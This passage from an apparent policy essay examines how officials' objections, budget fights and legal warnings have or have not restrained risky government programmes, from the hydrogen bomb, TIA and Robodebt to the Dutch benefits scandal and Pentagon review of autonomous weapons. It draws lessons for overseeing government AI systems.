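| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Project scientists; a navy undersecretary | Report and petition through the army; one meeting with Truman | Nothing | Nothing visible |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Eight advisers; three of five commissioners | Formal reports to the commission and the president | Perhaps the commission's own approval, which it left to Truman | A debate, a public statement and a strategy review |
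| Surveillance, 2004 | Acting attorney general, his lawyers and the FBI director | White House meetings, then Bush in person | The usual certification; the FBI's participation | Bulk internet collection stopped, then resumed under a court order |

In 2004 the attorney general's signature was required only by custom, and Bush replaced it overnight with Gonzales's. It mattered mainly because it came with a deadline. The old authorisation expired on 11 March, so the White House could not ignore Comey's refusal to sign in the way that the army had let Szilard's petition sit with one official after another. Gonzales's signature was also a poor substitute, because NSA staff and companies had been relying on the attorney general's judgement that they were acting lawfully.

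The threat to resign then made it politically risky to continue the programme. It was credible because several senior people were ready to leave together, and because Mueller could withdraw the FBI from the programme as well as resign. It was also an election year, and a mass departure would have led reporters to ask about a secret programme. Bush wrote in his memoir that he thought of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the top two officials in the Justice Department left rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss a prosecutor. Bard's resignation in 1945 put no such pressure on the government, because he left alone, during a war, and the public had never heard of the bomb.

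Bush heard the legal objections and learned of the likely resignations on the same morning, so nobody can say for certain which moved him. The threat of resignations probably mattered more, because the objections had been available to his staff for months and Gonzales was still rejecting them four days later.

The hydrogen bomb's opponents also had some leverage of this kind. The commissioners had warned Truman that an all-out programme would need the support of scientists and might not get it. But enough scientists helped, including Fermi, who worked on calculations for the weapon in 1950, a few months after calling it evil.

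Regular renewal is the feature of the surveillance programme that an agency could most easily copy for an AI system already in use. It gives a new official a chance to refuse what a predecessor accepted. It would not have helped in 1945, because the decision to drop the first bomb could be made only once. In 2002 it did little good, since each renewal relied on the same lawyer's opinion.

### Were the objectors right?

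The advisers of 1949 underestimated the Soviet Union. The six who wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally wrote that it was "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade. The Soviet Union tested a device with some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953 and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, six years after the advisers met. Supporters of an American bomb had correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would eventually build one. If the United States had kept an unconditional promise, it would have faced Soviet hydrogen bombs without any of its own.

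York, who had directed one of the laboratories that designed these bombs, nevertheless judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled committee had been basically correct. The best case for the objectors relies on Smyth's point that a refusal was reversible. The American programme took 33 months from Truman's order to the first test. If Truman had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then moved at the same speed, the United States would have had a device in about May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. Its large stock of atomic bombs would probably have made that gap tolerable. But the estimate assumes that the Soviet programme would have gone at the same pace whatever the Americans did, and that the Americans would have found a workable design as quickly after a later start. Nobody in 1949 had foreseen the design that worked, which dates from 1951.

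The other objectors also have a mixed record. Franck's group doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, but Japan surrendered within days of Nagasaki. Historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed to the surrender and how much the Soviet declaration of war did. There is little evidence that listening to the lawyers in 2004 did the harm that was feared. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the surveillance programme had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, though Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, rated it much more highly.

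An official can consider an objection and still overrule it. Truman had the arguments on both sides in writing when he approved the hydrogen bomb, though whether he chose well is still open to debate. The petition of 1945 received no such consideration. The objectors lost both times, but the hydrogen bomb decision is the better model for a government to follow.

These cases can't show how often dissent succeeds, because they are not a random sample. They are famous because the stakes were enormous and somebody eventually released the papers. Historians would find little trace of an official who quietly talked a minister out of a bad programme in its first week, or of one whose objection went into a file that is still secret. The surviving record can also favour the objectors. For the events of March 2004, the inspectors general had Goldsmith's and Mueller's notes and Comey's testimony. Gonzales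 gave them his side, but Card, Yoo and David Addington, Cheney's lawyer, declined to be interviewed or did not reply.

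## Do fights over money restrain a programme?

An official who loses an argument about a programme may still be able to refuse to fund it. Budget cuts can slow or end a programme without anyone having to prove that it is dangerous. But when Congress cut off money for a Pentagon data-mining programme in 2003, much of the work continued under a secret budget, while the research meant to protect people's privacy stopped.

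### Who controls the money

In the United States, the first check on spending is internal. Departments send their plans to the White House budget office, which can cut a request before the president sends it to Congress. After Congress approves the money, the office releases it in instalments and can attach conditions. A sceptical budget official can delay a programme without persuading the department head who wants it. But the office works for the president, so it is unlikely to hold up a programme that the president supports.

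Congress can refuse to fund a programme, or fund it on condition that officials report on it first or use it only in certain ways. To do either well, it needs to know what it is paying for. Belasco, an analyst at Congress's research service, explained in *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) that Congress funds military research in large accounts and the law often doesn't name individual projects. Committee reports may set amounts for those projects, and the Pentagon treats these amounts as binding. Departments can also move money between projects or accounts, within limits that Congress sets. This helps managers deal with surprises, but it can also keep a project going after it has lost its original sponsor.

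Classified budgets make it harder for fights over money to restrain a programme. Congress describes secret programmes in an annex that the public can't read. Members of Congress can read it, but they can't ask outside experts whether the plans make sense, and an official in another department may not know there is anything to object to.

### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had left the Reagan White House over the Iran-Contra scandal. Its best-known project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in records such as visa applications, car rentals and card payments. One of Poindexter's researchers acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result" (Sniffen, 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research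 lives on at other agencies*).

A senior Pentagon official put TIA's cost at $10 million for 2003, while a privacy group counted $112 million. Belasco found that the $10 million paid only for joining the various tools into one system. All the research in Poindexter's office came to $137.5 million. Anyone who wanted to defund TIA first had to decide how much of this research counted as TIA.

In February 2003 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that gave the government 90 days to report on the programme or lose the money. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes this as a halt to all funding, but Belasco found in March that the work was continuing and that DARPA had already committed $7.4 million of the $10 million. In May the government delivered the required report, which included a budget and a timetable. After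 Congress and the public objected, DARPA also dropped a project that would have used betting markets to predict events.

The two houses then disagreed about what to do. The House bill, in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), limited deployment of the system, while the Senate version, in the Congressional Record six days later, cut off money for the research itself. The Senate's position won in September. The final law banned spending on TIA or "any successor program", and the negotiators told DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately.

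However, the ban did not apply to a set of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Congress described these tools in the classified annex and allowed agencies to use them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

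Congressional officials would not say which projects had survived. National Journal (2006) later traced two of the most important to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at NSA headquarters.

| Part of Poindexter's research | After September 2003 |
|---|---|
| Prototype joining the tools together | Moved to ARDA under the name Basketball; funded until at least September 2004 |
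| Genoa II, which helped analysts anticipate attacks | Moved to ARDA under the name Topsail; received a $3.7 million contract in October 2005 |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, a group of 18 data-mining projects | Some continued under intelligence agencies |
| War games, automated translation and detection of biological attacks | Four projects stayed at DARPA |
| Two privacy-protection tools | Lost their funding |

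The work often continued under the same contracts. A company with a $19 million contract for the prototype told its subcontractors that a new sponsor had come forward, and an employee reminded staff that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion". Congress also left alone ARDA's own similar programme, which had $64 million in contracts. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) noted that this programme had kept a low profile and had no figure as divisive as Poindexter.

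In February 2006 Wyden asked at a Senate hearing whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

The privacy tools found no new sponsor. Teresa Lunt, a researcher in California, was developing software that hid names in records, limited what each analyst could see and kept a permanent log to catch misuse. She offered to adapt it for ARDA but was told that the office did not want to enter "any area Congress doesn't want to fund", according to CBS News' *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed* (2004). Latanya Sweeney had built similar protection for the project that searched health records for signs of biological attacks. That project was one of the four that stayed at DARPA, but agencies that showed interest in her tool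 "came through with zero dollars".

In an audit published ten weeks after the funding ended, the inspector general criticised DARPA for not assessing the effects on privacy early on, and recommended appointing a privacy ombudsman for this kind of technology. By then most of the surviving work belonged to other agencies, but the advice was addressed to the Pentagon's research managers.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that Congress had driven data mining out of public view, blocked research on privacy and weakened the debate about what limits to set. Its point about the privacy research is hard to dispute, but its claim that the change had freed the work from earlier legal restrictions seems too strong, since the new law still limited where agencies could use the tools. The report relied on National Journal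 for its account of the transfers, so it does not independently confirm them.

Senator Daniel Inouye defended the surviving programmes by saying they had all the usual intelligence safeguards for citizens' civil liberties. This was less reassuring than it sounded, because the NSA was already conducting surveillance without warrants. National Journal found no evidence in its documents that the NSA had used TIA's tools for that surveillance.

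### The software for "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, would have used sensors and weapons in space and on the ground to shoot down incoming missiles. Computers would have had to control the whole system, so the Pentagon office in charge appointed a panel to advise on the software. One member, the computer scientist David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could ever trust that software.

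Parnas did not oppose military work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. They could never test the system under realistic conditions, and the war would be over too quickly for them to repair it in use, as programmers did when they flew out to Navy ships by helicopter.

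The argument rested on a difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge under slightly more weight usually bends slightly more, so engineers can learn a lot about the cases in between from a few tests. A program can be in an enormous number of states, and a tiny change in its input can produce a completely different result, so passing one test doesn't show that it will pass a very similar one.

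Others on the panel thought he had judged too hastily, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. In a letter, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1985) accused scientists who called reliable software impossible of speaking beyond their competence. The panel replied in December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It concluded that technology that could exist in several years could produce suitable software, but called battle management the "paramount" problem. It proposed groups of weapons that could work with little coordination, so that testers could judge the whole system from small parts.

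This is a reasonable answer to the problem of size, but it does not address a fault shared by every group's software, such as the same mistaken assumption about Soviet decoys. The panel also had an easier goal than Reagan's. It did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought a later system could work by making Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. The panel could have been right that an unreliable shield might still deter an attack, even if Parnas was right that nobody could rely on it to stop every missile. The panel reached its conclusion after its best-known doubter had left, so the remaining members' agreement is less convincing.

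Congress kept raising the initiative's budget for several years after the resignation, though it gave less than Reagan asked for. The Pentagon didn't give up the plan for a space-based shield until 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. One reason the funding continued was that it officially paid for research into whether a shield was possible, so supporters could treat doubts about feasibility as a reason to carry on, as with Truman's order on the hydrogen bomb. In his last essay, Parnas responded to a similar argument, that the initiative deserved funding for its useful research even if the shield could never work. He argued that military funding of computing research was inefficient.

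### Autonomous weapons in 2026

The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) develops drones and other unmanned weapons, and took over an earlier effort to buy thousands of cheap drones. It received $225.9 million in the 2026 financial year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the administration asked for $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, about 240 times as much, as part of a $75 billion request for drones and defences against them. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that most of the money would cover "all unmanned efforts", so some of the increase probably comes from bringing existing drone spending under one office.

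Of DAWG's $54.6 billion, $53.6 billion (98 per cent) depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The share for the Pentagon's whole budget was about 23 per cent, on figures from DefenseScoop (2026). By September the reconciliation bill looked increasingly likely to fail, which would leave DAWG with about $1 billion. The group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said its momentum would wane if it got none of the requested money (Breaking Defense, *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, 2026). He declined to describe the programmes at stake because all the group's systems are classified.

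The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command has the same funding problem. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robot warfare command led by a four-star general (Novelly (2026), *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his own version on 30 September (Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its start-up money was to come from the same doubtful kind of bill (Myers (2026), *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

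A new combatant command of this type also needs a law. But according to an internal memo of 30 November, which sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials also plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. Delegation could give the command people and responsibilities before Congress agrees to it, though it would not provide new funding.

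Senators raised safety at a hearing in the spring, pressing officials on how they would govern these weapons, train people to use them and authorise them legally, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Clash Over Pentagon's $54.6 Billion Drone Swarm Gamble* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. But the money was under threat because it was in a large bill that was hard to pass and also contained other priorities such as missile defence. If the bill fails, drone projects will lose money regardless of how careful they are.

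It is harder to tell whether testing has kept up. The Pentagon says the $53.6 billion would go to buying, operating and maintaining the systems, training people and "enabling capabilities", but doesn't say how much would pay for tests or legal review. If testing money had grown tenfold while DAWG's budget grew 240-fold, each dollar of testing would have to cover 24 times as much spending as before. That ratio would overstate the gap, because 10,000 copies of one drone don't need 10,000 times as much testing as a single copy. Many new designs arriving together would strain testing more. Extra money also does little without staff to spend it, and some of the Pentagon's Responsible AI posts are unfilled.

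### Slower, or only harder to see?

Budget fights have delayed some programmes. When Congress closed Poindexter's office, one company that had worked on the research reported a seven-figure budget shortfall, and by 2006 Topsail was losing its funding too. Drone manufacturers can't build weapons with money that Congress hasn't approved. But even if the full request for DAWG were defeated, its $1 billion would still be more than four times what it had the year before.

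Critics reply that cuts only drive the work into secret accounts. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* warned that breaking up the programme could breed many smaller ones. The evidence from TIA supports them, although Congress itself wrote the exception and provided the secret money, so officials weren't evading it. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy, told Sniffen that the whole congressional action looked "like a shell game". A $19 million contract is easy to move into an intelligence budget, but $53.6 billion of drones would be very difficult to hide there, even if officials can keep the details secret.

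The danger that safety work is cut first seems more general. Some agencies wanted to use data mining, but the privacy tools mainly protected people outside the government, and no agency was willing to pay for them once their programme had become toxic. There is a hint of the same problem at DAWG. Marks seemed particularly worried about what a cut would do to common standards, control interfaces and training. One special forces unit had told him it was using six to eight systems, each requiring different skills.

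The size of a budget cut is a poor guide to its effect on risk, because a cut that falls on safety work can leave people worse off even though the programme shrinks. As an invented example, suppose a programme spends $90 million on building a system and $10 million on making it safe. The risk rises in proportion to the building work, and the safety work halves it. If managers meet a $15 million cut by ending the safety work and trimming $5 million from the rest, the risk rises by almost 90 per cent. If they always cut the safety work first, the total cut would have to exceed $55 million before the public was safer than at the start.

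A condition on spending avoids some of these problems, because the programme and its safety staff can keep working while officials answer questions. Wyden's 2003 condition got Congress a report, but after the later ban he had to ask where the projects had gone. The House's plan to restrict deployment might have let the privacy research continue openly, though nobody can know whether DARPA would have finished it. For an AI programme, Congress could put the testing money in a separate budget line that managers can't spend on anything else, and require it to follow the work if another agency takes over. Congress would still need people with the right clearance to check that the tests had happened.

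## What happened when officials warned that government algorithms were unlawful?

Welfare programmes are easier to study than secret ones because the people they harm can go to court and inquiries can publish the files. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials warned in writing that their governments were treating benefit claimants unlawfully, but both governments carried on for years. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. The Dutch benefits office used machine learning to choose which families to check, but its best-known internal warning concerned decisions that officials had made by hand.

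### How averaging produced false debts

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their entitlement depended on what they earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. It divided each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission. If the average was higher than the person had reported, the department asked for evidence that the report was right. Anyone who could not provide it got a demand for repayment. Staff ran the process by hand at first, and an online system followed in July 2016.

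Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The year's income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the worker seems to have failed to report $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the worker appears to owe $450 for each of those fortnights, or $5,850 in total, but actually owes nothing.

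Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Before Robodebt, staff had used it rarely, usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Human Services knew it was unreliable for other people. In the department's 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), which covers the public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of the people contacted did not respond, far more than the department had assumed, so the averaged figure was likely to become final for many of them.

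By the time the scheme stopped in November 2019, the government had claimed at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest compensation. Justice Beach also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

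### The legal advice of 2014

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law and policy. In late 2014 its in-house lawyers advised that a debt calculated from an annual average "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". There is no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. But Social Services emailed Human Services a list of its objections in January 2015. Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for compliance, passed the list to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed every mention of averaging and of the need for new legislation from the draft brief for ministers.

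Social Services sent more advice, and the final brief told the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison approved further work on 20 February. By 3 March, however, Human Services had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out the warning and any mention of averaging. It included the sentence "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, in a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

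The lawyers' objection had therefore changed only the proposal's wording. The new wording also quietened the objectors, because it did not mention averaging and so seemed to have met their complaint. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that she had not known Human Services would go ahead with averaging. The Royal Commission accepted this, though it thought she had avoided looking too closely. It was more critical of Morrison, who had known in February that legislation was needed and did not ask in March why that need had disappeared.

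### A changed opinion and an unfinished one

By the end of 2016 the public was complaining loudly about the scheme. On 6 January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had already been using averaging on a large scale for 18 months without legal advice. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reported that one of the department's lawyers, Mark Gladman, told a colleague that the argument in favour was "weak". Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates government agencies, was starting an inquiry. According to the Royal Commission, the department's permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, told officers to stop working on the advice because the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful.

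Social Services, by contrast, already held advice from 2014 that it did not want. It asked Anne Pulford, a lawyer who had worked on that advice, to look again, and she now advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that her new advice was wrong and that a policy official had pressured her. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. It later supplied both opinions but falsely said that Human Services had adjusted its process to meet the earlier concerns.

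In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt complied with the law. His office had relied heavily on a letter from the head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, who did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked. The inquiry might have stopped the scheme, but the departments instead cited its report in the scheme's defence whenever critics questioned it.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard individual claimants' appeals, had meanwhile ruled on 8 March that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt. Human Services didn't appeal. The department lost little by accepting defeat in one case, and it avoided a court ruling that could have applied to everyone.

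In 2018 Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, asked to seek outside legal advice. Her superiors refused, but a more senior colleague with similar doubts later agreed. Clayton Utz, a law firm, sent draft advice on 14 August. A witness said the department had considered it potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme and had done nothing to finalise it, according to InQueensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022). Campbell, by then head of Social Services, said she did not learn of the draft until November 2019.

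The government finally acted on a lawyer's warning because a judge was about to decide the same question. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, brought test cases in the Federal Court. The government then asked the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, who advised in September that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and eight days later the court, with the government's consent, declared one claimant's debt unlawful. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of a later government, credits the court with ending the scheme, which is broadly fair, although the ruling came after the government had announced the change.

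### Findings and compensation

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026.

| Office at the time | Royal Commission's finding | Corruption finding |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance manager, Human Services (Mark Withnell) | Deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services in 2015 |
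| Head of Human Services (Kathryn Campbell) | Knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent | Not corrupt |
| Chief lawyer, Human Services (Annette Musolino) | Failed to give advice that her superiors did not want | Not corrupt |
| Deputy secretary, Social Services (Serena Wilson) | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Senior official, Social Services (Catherine Halbert) | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
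| Minister for Social Services (Scott Morrison) | Took a misleading proposal to Cabinet without asking an obvious question | Not corrupt |

The two bodies were answering different questions, as the corruption watchdog looked only at whether specific conduct met the legal definition of corruption and did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because they could not use key admissions in a criminal trial. The watchdog had at first declined to investigate any of the six, and reconsidered only after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest.

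Morrison, who was prime minister when the scheme ended, apologised for it in June 2020. He welcomed the 2026 findings and said he had relied on and followed departmental advice, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*. This defence is reasonable for ministers who saw only the final proposal, but weaker for Morrison, who had also seen the February brief.

A first class action settlement in 2021 gave claimants about $112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest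 class action settlement approved* (2026).

The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money that nobody owed. The scheme was supposed to save money, but the settlements alone cost about $660 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For several years, the benefits office of the Dutch tax service used a self-learning model to give parents' applications for childcare allowance a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the office stopped using to assess risk in October 2018. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax service still held records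 of the second nationalities of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. The authority fined the tax service €2.75 million in December 2021.

The model helped decide which parents to check, but not how much they owed. Much of the financial ruin came from a strict reading of the law, under which a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's allowance. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for these disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but it would not have reduced the amount a family had to repay after failing one.

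The case that exposed the scandal, which officials called CAF 11 Hawaii, began in 2014 when a fraud team, not the model, suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Before asking the parents for information, the team stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used the agency. Many of these families could no longer use childcare.

### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen's job was to make sure that the benefits office followed the law, and in December 2016 her manager asked her to look into the Hawaii case. On 8 March 2017, the Council of State ruled that the office had wrongly stopped an allowance. Within a week, Palmen had finished a memo calling the tax service's conduct reprehensible. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, she wrote that officials had left parents' objections unanswered for a long time and had used the wrong legal grounds. She advised changing course completely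 and compensating the parents.

The management team discussed the memo at an away-day on 14 March. It set up a working group to examine compensation and talk to the parents' lawyer, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The managers therefore responded to Palmen's memo but did not follow her advice. The working group met twice that month without discussing the memo as a separate item. The director of the benefits office apparently did not raise the memo with the head of the tax service, preferring to wait for an investigation by the National Ombudsman. In August the ombudsman also recommended compensation, but the first Hawaii families received it only in December 2019, after an outside committee had recommended it too.

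The memo was also hard to find. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021) reports that government auditors who later examined the case never received the minutes of the away-day, and that the employee concerned could not explain why. PwC also found an email from March 2020 in which an official mentioned, as if it were common knowledge, that the benefits office had three years earlier rejected the proposal to stop the Hawaii case. In October 2020 the government gave parliament a version of the memo with Palmen's personal policy opinions removed, according to the covering letter, *Verzoek documenten bij AO 15 oktober 2020* (2020). Parliament got the full text that December, about three years and nine months after Palmen wrote it.

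Later that month a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, its report on the scandal. It concluded that the benefits office had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, reported that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law.

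Several outside groups helped end the Dutch practices. Journalists and a few members of parliament exposed them, the Council of State abandoned its strict reading, and the data protection authority ruled on the use of nationality. Palmen's memo was about the Hawaii case, so it is evidence of how an office handles a legal warning, but not one about an algorithm.

In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents. While she held the post, the press reported on another internal memo, this time about which documents parents could see. A spokesperson said Palmen had not seen the memo.

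### How a written warning loses its force

In both countries the warnings reached only people who could not or would not act on them. According to SBS, Holmes observed at a hearing that Social Services had legal advice on data matching but had not passed it on to Human Services, which had never received any. Human Services had asked for legal help three times in 2015 without asking whether averaging was lawful. Palmen's memo got only as far as the managers of the office she was criticising, who had the most to lose from following it.

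Keeping legal advice in draft made it easier to ignore, because officials received a warning but no final opinion that they would have to act on or explain away. Holmes called the practice an "alarming feature" of the departments' legal work, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. Consultants' reports can also be left unfinished. In 2017 PwC's Australian firm almost finished a critical report on Robodebt for Human Services, which paid the full price but never took delivery. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had made that decision.

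The pressure for savings helps explain why so many people went along with this. Robodebt was supposed to provide most of the package's $1.7 billion in savings, and the government could not achieve those savings without averaging. A lawyer who objected to the method was therefore also putting the budget at risk. The Royal Commission described a perceived need to "just get it done", and one official testified to a fear of delivering bad news.

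Later ministers had their own reasons not to ask whether the scheme was lawful. Christian Porter, one of Morrison's successors, assumed that the Cabinet process had dealt with the legal questions. Alan Tudge, who ran Human Services, believed that Cabinet's decision bound him. Both relied on an approval that Cabinet had given without being told of the warning, so the original omission became harder to correct over time.

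The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended rules against several of these steps. It said departments should attach any legal advice about the need for new legislation to their budget proposals, and say whether the Australian Government Solicitor, a central legal office, agrees with it. They should finish draft advice within three months or record why they haven't. It also said officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

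The requirement to consult the central legal office is probably the most useful. In 2015 Human Services could have attached the 2014 advice and claimed that the plan had changed, but a lawyer from outside both departments might have asked what had changed. The three-month rule is easier to get around, because officials can comply by recording a reason to abandon the draft. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had carried out the recommendations on budgets and the Ombudsman by March 2026.

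### Would more dissent have helped?

Officials objected to Robodebt at every stage, which suggests that the problem was not simply a lack of brave officials. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that the first objector was Tenille Collins, an assistant director who complained in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her supervisors in 2016 and then to Campbell herself. Other staff said they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

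Extra warnings from lower-ranking officials add little if they all pass through the same managers. Suppose a warning must pass through four people to reach a minister, and each passes it on half the time. It reaches the minister about 6 per cent of the time. Sending a second, independent warning raises the chance of at least one arriving to about 12 per cent, while removing two of the four people raises the chance for a single warning to 25 per cent. In practice, a second warning would usually help less than this, because the same managers would block both.

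Morrison's February brief shows that a warning may not be enough even when it arrives. Unlike the American surveillance programme that James Comey refused to certify in 2004, Robodebt needed no regular legal certificate, so the department could keep sending demands while its lawyers disagreed.

The case for more dissent is strongest for a few senior people at particular moments. If Wilson and her colleagues had given the Ombudsman the 2014 advice when they met his staff in January 2017, Robodebt might have ended more than two years earlier. That required candour from officials who already knew about the problem, rather than more objectors. The lawyers' written advice did not stop the scheme, but it later helped show what officials had known, which strengthened the claim behind the second settlement.

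Both cases probably make outside checks look stronger than they would be for a secret AI programme. A Robodebt claimant with old payslips could prove the calculation wrong, and a tribunal could follow it. A person wrongly selected by a classified model may never learn that the model exists, and even a lawyer inside the programme may be unable to work out why it selected that person.

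## Which officials can stop a military AI system today, and do those checks work?

People wrongly targeted by a weapon can rarely challenge the decision in court, so their safety depends mostly on the officials who review the weapon before use. In the United States, four senior Pentagon officials share the power to refuse certain autonomous weapons. But most military AI never reaches them, and another official can exempt a weapon from their review.

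### The senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A missile sent against a particular column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous because the column is a specific group, while a missile sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

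An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it is exempt. Three officials must approve it before formal development, and three must also approve it before it is fielded, or made available for real operations. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, is one of the three both times.

| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they must verify |
|---|---|---|
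| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment"; test plans exist; lawyers have done a preliminary review |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Realistic tests have assessed the weapon; engineers can reprogram it quickly; someone will monitor it in use; lawyers have done a full review |

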